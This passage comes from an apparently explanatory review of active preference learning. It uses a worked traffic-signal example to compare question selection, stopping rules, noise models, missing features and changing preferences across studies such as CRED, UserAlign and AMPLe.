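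| Method | Coffee task | Delivery task | Ease of choosing (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Random movements and settings | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
| Questions around the current estimate | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

The first rival method also used information gain, so its lower scores suggest that a good formula can't make up for poor candidates. Its scores differed significantly from CRED's on the delivery task but not on the coffee task. The second rival's results varied widely on the coffee task, where the correlations for the middle half of participants spanned 0.88. In simulation, it stopped finding informative questions after about eight answers. This fits the concern that questions built around an early estimate may never test it, although the study didn't deliberately introduce early errors.

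The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, so that the true reward would be known. Errors in that setting are mostly slips or misunderstandings. People who are still working out what they want might respond differently to the same questions.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a different kind of unreliable early evidence. A person first demonstrates a task to a robot but can't attend to everything at once. She might keep a coffee cup well away from a laptop but forget about its distance from people. The robot detects from the demonstrations which features she neglected and replaces its beliefs about them with a flat prior, while keeping what it learned about the others. Choosing questions by information gain then leads it to ask about the neglected features, because it is most uncertain about those. It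 also tells her what it is unsure about and asks her to focus on that.

In simulations, the flat prior improved the reward by 13% after five questions and 11% after ten, compared with standard question selection. In a user study, 12 people answered ten questions per task. The prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. The explanations made the questions easier to answer and reduced mental workload. As in the CRED study, participants followed set objectives. The robot also had exact information about which features needed attention, so the study doesn't show what happens when its diagnosis is wrong.

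In the simulations, explanations worked less well over longer sessions. With one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because answers based only on the distance to people don't show how to balance that distance against everything else. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features herself. Explanations therefore seem most useful early on, and Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot resolves its uncertainty.

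For the signal plans, the system would similarly keep most of the user's answers but reconsider what it inferred from a doubtful one. With only one answer, it would return to equal probabilities. The approach becomes more useful with many objectives, because the system can discount what the user said about cyclists, for example, without discarding what she said about cars.

### Asking the same question again

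In the signal-plan table, asking about A and C again has the highest information gain, even though the user has just answered that question. It yields 0.21 bits, three times as much as either new question. The hypotheses' predictions still differ most for that pair, so this case needs no special rule for checking early answers.

This calculation assumes independent errors, but the user may repeat a misreading, or repeat her first answer to be consistent. If she repeats her first answer half the time regardless of her preference, the gain from asking again falls to 0.08 bits, barely more than the gain from a new question. If she does so 60% of the time, it falls to 0.06 bits, less than the gain from a new question.

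A system can reduce this risk by changing the form of the question. It could swap the columns, or replace the table with a short animation of someone crossing the road. It could also ask about a fourth plan that resembles C, which tests the same trade-off without looking like a repeat. But if her answers then differ, the new format may have changed what she was thinking about, as happened when annotators scored single responses differently from pairs.

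Repeating a question is most worthwhile when the estimate depends heavily on its answer, the options differ greatly in value to the user, and the system would act differently if the answer were reversed. It is a poor use of time when the options are close in value, because a mistake would matter very little to the user.

### Which plan to choose if the questions end now

A system that has to act now needs a rule for choosing a plan from its weighted hypotheses. The examples so far maximise expected worth, which selects plan A after the wrong first answer (6.59, against 6.00 for B and 4.41 for C). Minimax regret doesn't use the probabilities. It selects the plan with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the best plan. The user could lose up to 4.2 with A (if w = 0.2), 1.6 with B (if w is 0.2 or 0.8) and 4.2 with C (if w = 0.8), so minimax regret selects B.

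Plan B gives this user a regret of 1.6 instead of 4.2, so minimax regret protects her usefully here. But it still recommends B after four answers, when C has the highest expected worth, 6.53. By then the hypothesis w = 0.8 has a probability of only 0.02, but it affects the minimax regret calculation as much as before. Unless the system eventually drops unlikely hypotheses, it will never recommend plan C, however many right answers she gives.

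One compromise is to minimise the largest regret among hypotheses with a probability of at least 5%. In the example, this selects plan B after each of the first three answers and plan C after the fourth. The result depends on the cut-off, since at 10% the system would drop w = 0.2 after the first answer and install plan A. Hypotheses below the cut-off should still keep their weights so that later answers can bring them back.

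### When to stop asking

The same quantities can tell the system when to stop. It can stop when the expected loss from its chosen plan is small, when the worst-case regret is small, or when the next answer would improve the choice by less than the question costs the user. For the third rule, the value of a question is

the expected worth of the best plan after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, − the expected worth of the best plan now.

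The next table shows these quantities during the session in which the user makes one mistake and then says "C over A", "C over B" and "C over A". The value column gives the value of asking about A and C next, and the actual regret is for the plan with the highest expected worth.

| Answers so far | Plan with the highest expected worth | Expected loss | Plan and worst-case regret, 5% cut-off | Value of the next question | Actual regret |
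|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wrong) | A | 0.47 | B, 1.6 | 0.15 | 4.2 |
| 2 | B | 0.70 | B, 1.6 | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| 3 | B | 0.71 | B, 1.6 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| 4 | C | 0.32 | C, 0.5 | 0.07 | 0 |

Expected loss is lower after the mistaken first answer than after the next two correct ones. A system that stops when expected loss falls below 0.5 would stop after the first answer and install plan A, a loss of 4.2 for the user. With a limit of 0.4, it would continue to the fourth answer and choose C. Expected loss is calculated from the same probabilities that the mistake distorted, so the system can't use it to detect the mistake. Giving the first answer half the usual reliability raises the expected loss after it to 0.89, so the system keeps asking under either limit. Requiring a minimum number of questions, such as three or four, is a cruder safeguard that doesn't depend on the noise model.

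The worst-case rule is more cautious here. If the system stops when the regret is at most 0.5, it continues until the fourth answer and chooses the right plan. But the system would ask more questions than necessary if two hypotheses remained plausible and the user's answers couldn't easily separate them.

Under the third rule, if the burden of answering a question equals 0.1 points of worth to the user, the system keeps asking until the fourth answer, then installs C. If the burden equals 0.2 points, the system stops after the first answer and installs A. The rule accounts for only the next answer, so it can undervalue a question. After the mistake, asking about A and B has a value of zero, since the system would install A whichever one the user picked. But if she picked B twice, the system would switch to B. A system that could ask only about A and B would stop too soon, so it should consider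 short sequences of questions, or at least check that the information gain is also low.

The burden a question places on the user is hard to measure. A traffic expert might spend ten seconds on an answer, while someone testing an exoskeleton might have to walk for several minutes. The burden probably also grows as the user loses patience, which favors asking the most important questions first.

### A guarantee without random mistakes

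Shao and colleagues prove how many questions are enough for a user whose preference is a weighted sum of k objectives. The proof uses their threshold model of answers, where ε is the largest gap in worth that the user can't notice. The algorithm first compares the policies that are best for each single objective and takes the winner as a benchmark. It then measures the worth of several other policies relative to the benchmark. To do this, it needs a "do nothing" policy worth 0 that it can mix with a real one. For example, running a policy on a random half of days and doing nothing on the rest is worth half as much as running it every day.

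Suppose that leaving the junction without signals is worth 0 and ε is 0.1. If the user wrongly picks plan A over plan C at the start, A becomes the benchmark. The system then asks her to compare A with using C on half of days, and she picks C, because 3.8 is more than 3.4. It next offers C on a third of days, then on 40%, and she picks A both times. When it offers C on 44% of days, she can't tell the two options apart, so C must be worth about 2.25 times as much as A. This gives w = 0.198 and leads to the right plan.

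Her first mistake does no lasting harm because the algorithm uses that answer only to choose a benchmark. A mistake during the search can do lasting harm, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. If C had been the benchmark and she had picked A over C during the search, the system would have ruled out every ratio in which A is worth less than C. It would have closed in on equal worth (w = 0.5) and plan B. She would also never have said "indistinguishable", the signal to stop.

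The number of questions grows in proportion to k log(k/ε), so it rises only slightly faster than the number of objectives. With d linearly independent objectives, the first theorem limits the loss to a constant times

(√k + 1)^(d + 14/3) × ε^(1/3).

The second theorem reduces the factor in front of ε^(1/3) to k^(13/6), but the designer has to set a parameter that depends on ε in advance. With 11 independent objectives, the number in Amsterdam, the factor is about 9 billion in the first theorem and about 180 in the second. Neither gives a practical estimate of the loss, but the ε^(1/3) term shows how the bound depends on the smallest differences the user can notice. To halve that term, she would have to notice differences one-eighth as large, and asking her more questions would not give her that ability.

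### The case for committing quickly

Pădurean and colleagues designed the UserAlign method for people who will answer only a few questions. At each step, it picks as its favorite the reply that ranks highest under the current best-fitting preference. It then finds the challenger, the reply that could beat the favorite by the largest margin under any preference it has not ruled out. If that margin is no more than a chosen threshold, it stops and returns the favorite. Otherwise, it asks the user to compare the two.

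The original version of this method keeps every preference that fits the answers reasonably well under the logistic model. It comes with a proof that, 95% of the time at the paper's settings, the final reply is within the threshold of the best. But the proof requires a margin for error so wide that, at those settings, the system can't rule out any preference before the 24th answer if preferences have two dimensions, or before about the 450th if they have 64, as in the dinner task.

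UserAlign assumes that every answer is consistent and free of noise, so it rules out any candidate preference that contradicts an answer. If no candidates remain, it falls back on the single preference that best fits the answers. Pădurean and colleagues argue that this assumption is realistic for short sessions on a specific task, where people usually have clear and stable preferences.

Treating answers this way changes the next question about the signal plans. After "A over C", plan A is the favorite. If w = 0.2 were still possible, the strongest challenger would be C, which could beat A by 4.2, so the system would repeat the doubtful comparison of A and C. Hard elimination leaves only values of w from 0.5 upwards, so the strongest challenger is B, which could beat A by only 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the system stops and installs A. With a lower threshold, it asks about A and B, and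 two correct answers lead it to B without another question about C.

However, her first answer is usually right, so she loses only 0.46 on average if the comparisons stop there. That could be acceptable for a dinner suggestion.

The study with 960 people used fixed numbers of comparisons, so it tested UserAlign's questions and final picks but not its stopping rule, which the researchers tested only in simulation. Some participants followed their own tastes and others answered as a character described to them. The table shows how often the final picks from UserAlign and from a second method beat the model's default reply. The second method used random pairs and fitted a logistic model to the answers.

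| Task and comparisons | Own tastes, UserAlign | Own tastes, random pairs | Character, UserAlign | Character, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner, 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% | 82.5% | 71.7% |
| Dinner, 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% | 89.2% | 78.3% |
| Game hero, 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% | 81.7% | 75.6% |
| Game hero, 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% | 90.0% | 81.5% |

A random reply from the pool won only 42–47% of the time, so most of the benefit came from asking any questions. UserAlign added 6 to 9 percentage points for people choosing dinner by their own tastes, but only 2 to 3 for those choosing a game hero. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The larger gains among people playing a character make sense if a written description gives them a clearer preference to follow, since the method assumes users have a clear preference.

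These results support stopping early in such tasks. People who chose a hero by their own tastes answered ten more comparisons for an improvement of less than 3 percentage points. But the win rates are averages over many users, so they don't show how badly the method served the people who made an early mistake. The comparison with random pairs also changed both the choice of questions and the treatment of noise, so it can't show that hard elimination itself helped.

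### When the choice can be undone

Committing early does less harm if the user can soon reverse the choice. Suppose that worth is measured per month. If the city installs plan A and reviews it after a month, this user loses 4.2. If the plan stays in place for ten years, she loses 504. The value of another question grows in the same way. After the first answer, asking about A and C again is worth 0.15 for a plan that lasts one month and about 18 for one that lasts ten years. If answering is as bad for her as losing 0.2, the question is worth asking only for the ten-year plan.

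A trial can also replace several questions. Once plan A is running, the user learns what it is like to cross the road on foot, so her next answer will probably be more reliable. An exoskeleton user learns about a faster gait in much the same way, by walking with it.

This works only if the system keeps its other hypotheses and the user gets a real chance to change the plan. If the city discards plan C and spends the next month adjusting the details of plan A, it has committed itself to plan A, even though the signals would be easy to reprogram. The trial can also do harm that no later answer can undo. A disappointing dinner suggestion is over by the next day, but a robot that carries a knife too close to someone may injure them. In the allocation of scarce housing, which Vayanos and colleagues studied, a family may lose a home before the system corrects its estimate.

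## When the noise model or every hypothesis is wrong

The system recovered from the mistaken "A over C" using β = 0.5, which was the user's real reliability. Suppose it had used β = 2 instead, with the same hypotheses, priors and answers.

| Answer | w = 0.2 (true) | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | Plan | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C (wrong) | 0.01% | 33.3% | 66.7% | A | 4.2 |
| C over A | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% | B | 1.6 |
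| C over B | 0.3% | 99.7% | 0.0% | B | 1.6 |
| C over A | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0.0% | B | 1.6 |

The true hypothesis ends with a probability of 0.6% instead of 51%. With β = 2, a user with w = 0.2 would choose A over C only about once in 4,400 times, so her mistake is almost impossible under the model. She would have to pick C over A six more times in a row before the system installed plan C, and she has only a 50% chance of doing that.

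Asking more questions makes the problem worse. Each "C over A" adds 0.69 to the log-odds of w = 0.2 against w = 0.5, but each "A over C" subtracts 7.71. Since she errs 11% of the time on this pair, the true hypothesis, w = 0.2, loses 0.22 per answer on average. It also loses on the other two pairs, so the more she answers, the more weight the system puts on w = 0.5. This happens even though the true hypothesis is in the weighted set, because the choice model makes a false one fit better.

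The system assumes a β four times too high, so the gap in worth that fits her rate of mistakes is four times too small. If the list included every value of w, her answers about A and C would lead the system to w = 0.425. The list has only three values, and the best fit among them is w = 0.5.

If β is too low, the system learns slowly. With β = 0.1, the same four answers leave the three hypotheses at 0.43, 0.34 and 0.23, and the system still chooses plan B. It would need 16 right answers in a row about A and C to give w = 0.2 a probability of 95%, compared with 6 at β = 0.5. The system can also exaggerate a user's tastes. If it asked only about A and C, it would estimate w = 0.25 for a user whose true w is 0.45, and would choose plan C even though she likes B best. She would lose only 0.15, though, and for the original user the answers to all three questions still favour the true hypothesis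 on average. In this example, it is safer to set β too low than too high.

### Repairing the update

The next table shows where the four answers lead under several repairs.

| Update | w = 0.2 (true) | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, no repair | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | B |
| β = 2, every answer at a quarter of its weight | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.01 | B |
| β = 2, minimum error rate of 5% | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.00 | C |
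| β unknown (0.1, 0.5 or 2) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.13 | C |
| Constant flip, 11% | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 | C |

The second row uses tempering, which raises the probability of each answer to a power between 0 and 1, here 0.25. Tempering is easy to add to any Bayesian method, but it multiplies all the log-odds from the answers by the same number, so with equal priors it can't change which hypothesis leads. It reduces confidence in a wrong conclusion, but it also gives correct answers less weight. Tempering only the first answer would raise the probability of w = 0.2 to 0.68, but that works only if the mistake comes where the designer expected it.

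A minimum error rate limits how much one mistake can count against the true hypothesis. With a 5% minimum, the answer "A over C" counts against it by 2.3 instead of 7.7, and the answers to further questions about A and C favour it again on average. The minimum also means that even a very careful user can never give a decisive answer.

The system can also learn β along with w by giving a probability to each pair of values, but this takes more answers than learning w alone. With three values of each, there are nine hypotheses. The four answers cut the probability of β = 2 from 33% to 10%, but they leave β = 0.1 at 54% and β = 0.5 at 35%, so they don't identify the right value.

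The last row is the update in AMPLe, a method for adapting a language model to one person's preferred balance of qualities such as helpfulness and humour (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024, *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*). AMPLe multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by 1 − γ if it agrees with the answer and by γ if it doesn't. The size of the gap has no effect, so this is the constant-flip model with an assumed error rate of γ.

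The usual logistic update can provably settle on the wrong weights even if the user never makes a mistake. In the proof, the user gives the first of two objectives a weight of 0.1. Nearly all the questions offer her an option that is one point worse on the first objective and no better on the second. She turns it down, as anyone who cares about the first objective would. But a logistic model with β = 1 gives this answer a higher probability the larger the first weight is, so hundreds of obvious answers push the estimated weight towards 1. AMPLe learns nothing from these answers, because all the hypotheses agree on them, and relies on the rare question that separates the hypotheses. The logistic update fails because it uses the wrong β, which models this error-free user as a noisy one.

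AMPLe has its own guarantee that the estimate approaches the truth, provided γ is higher than the user's error rate on the hardest question. For the signal plans, the hardest question is B against C, where the error rate is 31%. With γ = 0.35, the true hypothesis would end at 0.57 instead of 0.84. If some pairs are almost tied, γ has to be close to 0.5, and the system then learns very little from each answer.

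Oh and colleagues tested the update on simulated users who compared chatbot replies or summaries and answered wrongly about 10% and 20% of the time. The table shows how often the learned preference predicted the wrong answer to a new comparison.

| Questions and update | Replies, after 10 | Replies, after 20 | Summaries, after 10 | Summaries, after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, logistic | 5.5% | 6.1% | 14.1% | 13.2% |
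| Random, AMPLe's update | 11.0% | 5.4% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Even-split, logistic | 5.8% | 5.3% | 24.3% | 25.7% |
| Even-split, AMPLe's update | 4.0% | 3.5% | 8.7% | 5.8% |

With random questions, the new update was clearly worse after 10 answers and slightly better after 20. It helped early only with questions that split the hypotheses evenly. Part of that gain may come from better questions, because under a logistic model, searching for an even split favours comparisons between nearly identical options, as volume removal does. The researchers also chose true preferences that many of the available questions could test, which may have made the differences larger than usual.

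### A missing feature

None of these repairs helps if the user cares about something the system has no score for. Suppose plan A also gives cyclists their own green light, and the user values this at 5 points. With w = 0.2, plan A is worth 8.4 to her, C 7.6 and B 6, so she ranks B last. No value of w puts B last in the system's scores, which leave out the cyclists' light, because A beats B only when w is above 0.57 and C beats B only when it is below 0.43.

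Suppose the system asks each of the three questions ten times, and she answers in the proportions that β = 0.5 predicts. The system then assigns about 99% probability to w = 0.5 and installs plan B, her least favourite. Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another, so one that fits badly can still have a very high posterior probability if the others fit worse.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use β to detect this. Their robot arm learns how to move a cup from a person who guides it by hand. Its model has three features (efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop), and it infers a joint posterior over their weights and β. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the posterior peaked at the right weights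 and the highest β. After a real person's less exact demonstration, it peaked at the same weights but a lower β. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, a distance the model did not include, the posterior spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

The robot can therefore signal a problem when the most probable β is low under every hypothesis. Bobu and colleagues suggest it might then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input and carry on. They fix the length of the weight vector so that β is comparable across hypotheses.

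The same check would work for the user who cares about cyclists, but slowly. Every value of w fits her answers best with a β of about 0.05 or less, as if she were choosing almost at random. A simpler version of the check adds a "none of these" hypothesis, which gives every answer a probability of 0.5. On average, this hypothesis would need about 70 answers to become 20 times as likely as w = 0.5. A hypothesis with the right worth for each plan would need only about 24, but a system that has to learn those worths needs more. Few users will answer that many questions. It would be much quicker to ask her whether the table leaves out anything she cares about.

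Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially if its hypotheses are flexible enough to explain almost any single input. The remedy is to collect more, and more varied, input. Their examples use whole demonstrations, which carry far more information than a choice between two policies.

### People who answer by a different rule

The system may have the right features and still misinterpret the answers, because the user doesn't choose the way it assumes. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person in a grid world, a simulated maze. She heads for a reward at the bottom because the one at the top is too far away for her to consider. A system that assumes she considered both concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. Across the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming a noisily rational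 person did far more damage than the irrational behaviour itself. A consistent bias can still reveal a preference if the system's model of the user includes it.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether a nearly correct model of the person is good enough. It considers learning a single best-fitting reward from demonstrations, and measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed behaviour. The first theorem shows that, however small this divergence is, there is a possible person for whom the squared error in the reward is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by changing her behaviour at exactly the actions in the data and almost nowhere else. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to be like this.

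Their second theorem rules such cases out by requiring the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards, by at least a fixed amount c, as the reward changes. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × divergence.

A better model of the person therefore guarantees a smaller limit on the error, but the limit can still be too loose to use. For a single question about plans A and C, assuming β = 1 when it is really 0.5 gives a limit of about 1.4 on the squared error in w, although that squared error can't exceed 1. The limit is loose because the logistic curve flattens out where answers are almost certain, which makes c very small.

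The experiments were more encouraging than the limits. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, underestimated the chance of accidents or were still learning the task, and small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game of steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the players' actual behaviour, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell steadily. However, they pooled the ten players into one imitation of human play, which hides differences between people. They also made the intermediate models by blending in the players' actual behaviour, which a designer who doesn't know how people err couldn't do.

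These results are consistent with each other if the size of the modelling error matters most. A slightly wrong β is a small error, but treating a short-sighted person as far-sighted can be a large one, as can treating a user who misreads the columns as one who makes independent mistakes.

### Preferences that change

All the updates so far fit one preference function to the whole session. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, study assistants that serve the same person for longer. In their example, Kate asks for her favourite drink, and the assistant learns that it is Coke. Later she is sleepy and wants tea, so her preference depends on the situation. Later still she wants coffee when she is sleepy, so her preference has changed.

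They compare questions before an action with corrections after it. If an assistant asks questions only when it is unsure, it won't ask about a preference it wrongly believes it knows. They prove that the number of mistakes by an assistant that never learns from corrections can then grow in proportion to the number of tasks. An assistant that updates after its first mistake following each change makes about one mistake per change. Questions are necessary for a different reason: without them, the assistant has to guess whenever a request is ambiguous. If it asks k questions with m equally informative answers each, the chance of a mistake on an ambiguous task falls in proportion to 1 / mᵏ. With both kinds of feedback, the total number of mistakes is at most proportional to

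number of changes + (number of ambiguous tasks / mᵏ).

The proof assumes that a correction reveals the right action. Pairwise answers give less information, and they can be wrong. An assistant that rewrote its memory after every correction would also learn the user's mistakes.

In the experiments, language models played 40 users with household tasks and 20 users with shopping tasks. The assistants first learned each user's preferences, then took a test without feedback. After the researchers changed the preferences, the assistants learned again and took a second test. The table shows the percentage of tasks the assistants completed correctly.

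| Assistant | Household, before change | Household, after | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

On household tasks, the assistant that only asked questions did worse after the change than the one with no memory. It had stored confident notes about each user, so it no longer detected any ambiguity and rarely asked. Its shopping results improved after the change, so old notes don't always do this much harm. Corrections helped more than questions in both settings, and adding questions to them raised the final scores by only 0.5 and 3.4 points. Questions mainly helped the assistant avoid mistakes at the start.

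The choice of comparisons has the same weakness. When the posterior is almost certain, information gain is close to zero, so the system stops presenting comparisons at the same point that it becomes unable to detect a change. It needs an occasional check, or the user's reaction to the policy she is living with.

When preferences depend on the situation, a system that leaves the situation out is missing a feature. If the signal-plan user cares more about pedestrians on school days, a system that ignores the date will treat the difference as noise. It could learn one w for school days and another for holidays, but it would then have fewer answers for estimating each.

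### Forgetting old answers

One way to handle changing preferences is to give older answers less weight. If each new answer reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 20%, the original four answers, with β = 0.5, give w = 0.2 a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.51. The system doesn't have to store the answers. With equal priors, it can raise all its probabilities to the power of 0.8 before each update and rescale them, which is tempering applied repeatedly.

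But the system also forgets answers that are still right. At this rate, all the answers together never carry more weight than five new ones. However often the user picks C over A, the probability of w = 0.2 can't rise above 95%, and one mistaken answer then cuts it to 69%. If the system forgets more slowly, it is steadier but takes longer to detect a real change. Bıyık takes a more structured approach for robots, in which the robot learns a model of how the reward changes from hierarchical comparisons.

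### An error or a change?

An early error and a changed preference can both produce an old answer that conflicts with newer ones. The user may have had w = 0.2 all along and answered the first question wrongly. Or she may have had w = 0.8 at first and changed her mind before the second question. Her four answers are about eight times as likely if she changed her mind, because then none of them is a mistake. But if both starting preferences are equally likely, this is the better explanation only if the prior probability of a change at exactly that point is above 11%, which is also her error rate on the first question.

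Asking about A and C again doesn't show whether she slipped or changed her mind, because she now prefers C under both explanations. Both also lead to the same plan. The difference matters for her other early answers, which the system should keep if she slipped and discount if she changed her mind. A change is more plausible if she also picked A over B at the start, because the two early answers support each other. If she picked B instead, a single slip is more likely. With only one early answer, the system would do better to show it to her and ask whether she misread the table or now thinks differently, although she may not remember.

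Repeating the question is useful when the surprising answer is the latest one. Suppose she has picked C many times and then picks A. She will pick A again 11% of the time if this was a slip and 89% of the time if her w is now 0.8, so each repeat changes the odds between the two explanations by a factor of about eight. Changing the question's format guards against her misreading it the same way again. To test whether the situation explains the conflict, the system can ask the same question about a school day and a holiday, then repeat both. If the two answers differ in the same way each time, that suggests the situation is the cause, because a lasting change would affect both answers.

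### Simulated users who obey the model

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated users who answer by the rule the method assumes, or a similar one, as in the main tests by Escamocher and colleagues and by Zhou and Biyik. Researchers can measure regret in these simulations because they know the true preference. But the simulations leave out users who repeat the same misreading, care about an unlisted feature or change their minds, unless researchers program them in.

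Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half tested their algorithms on people other than the authors. Of those that did, only 41% included non-experts. Muslimani and Taylor also cite a finding that preference-learning algorithms behave differently with simulated and human answers.

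Their own study shows that simulated results sometimes carry over to people. They tested a method that trains a reward model on poor behaviour, labelled with the lowest reward, before asking for any preferences. Sixteen people then compared clips of simulated pendulums and carts. The method beat a standard one in both tasks, and in the cart task it performed about as well with human answers as with simulated ones. But both tasks have an objective goal, to swing a pole upright, so participants didn't have to work out their own tastes.

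Simulations could test more if researchers generated the answers under one rule and the learner assumed a different one. Oh and colleagues do this to a limited extent. AMPLe assumes a constant error rate, while their simulated users follow the logistic model, but those users still have fixed preferences and care only about the listed qualities.
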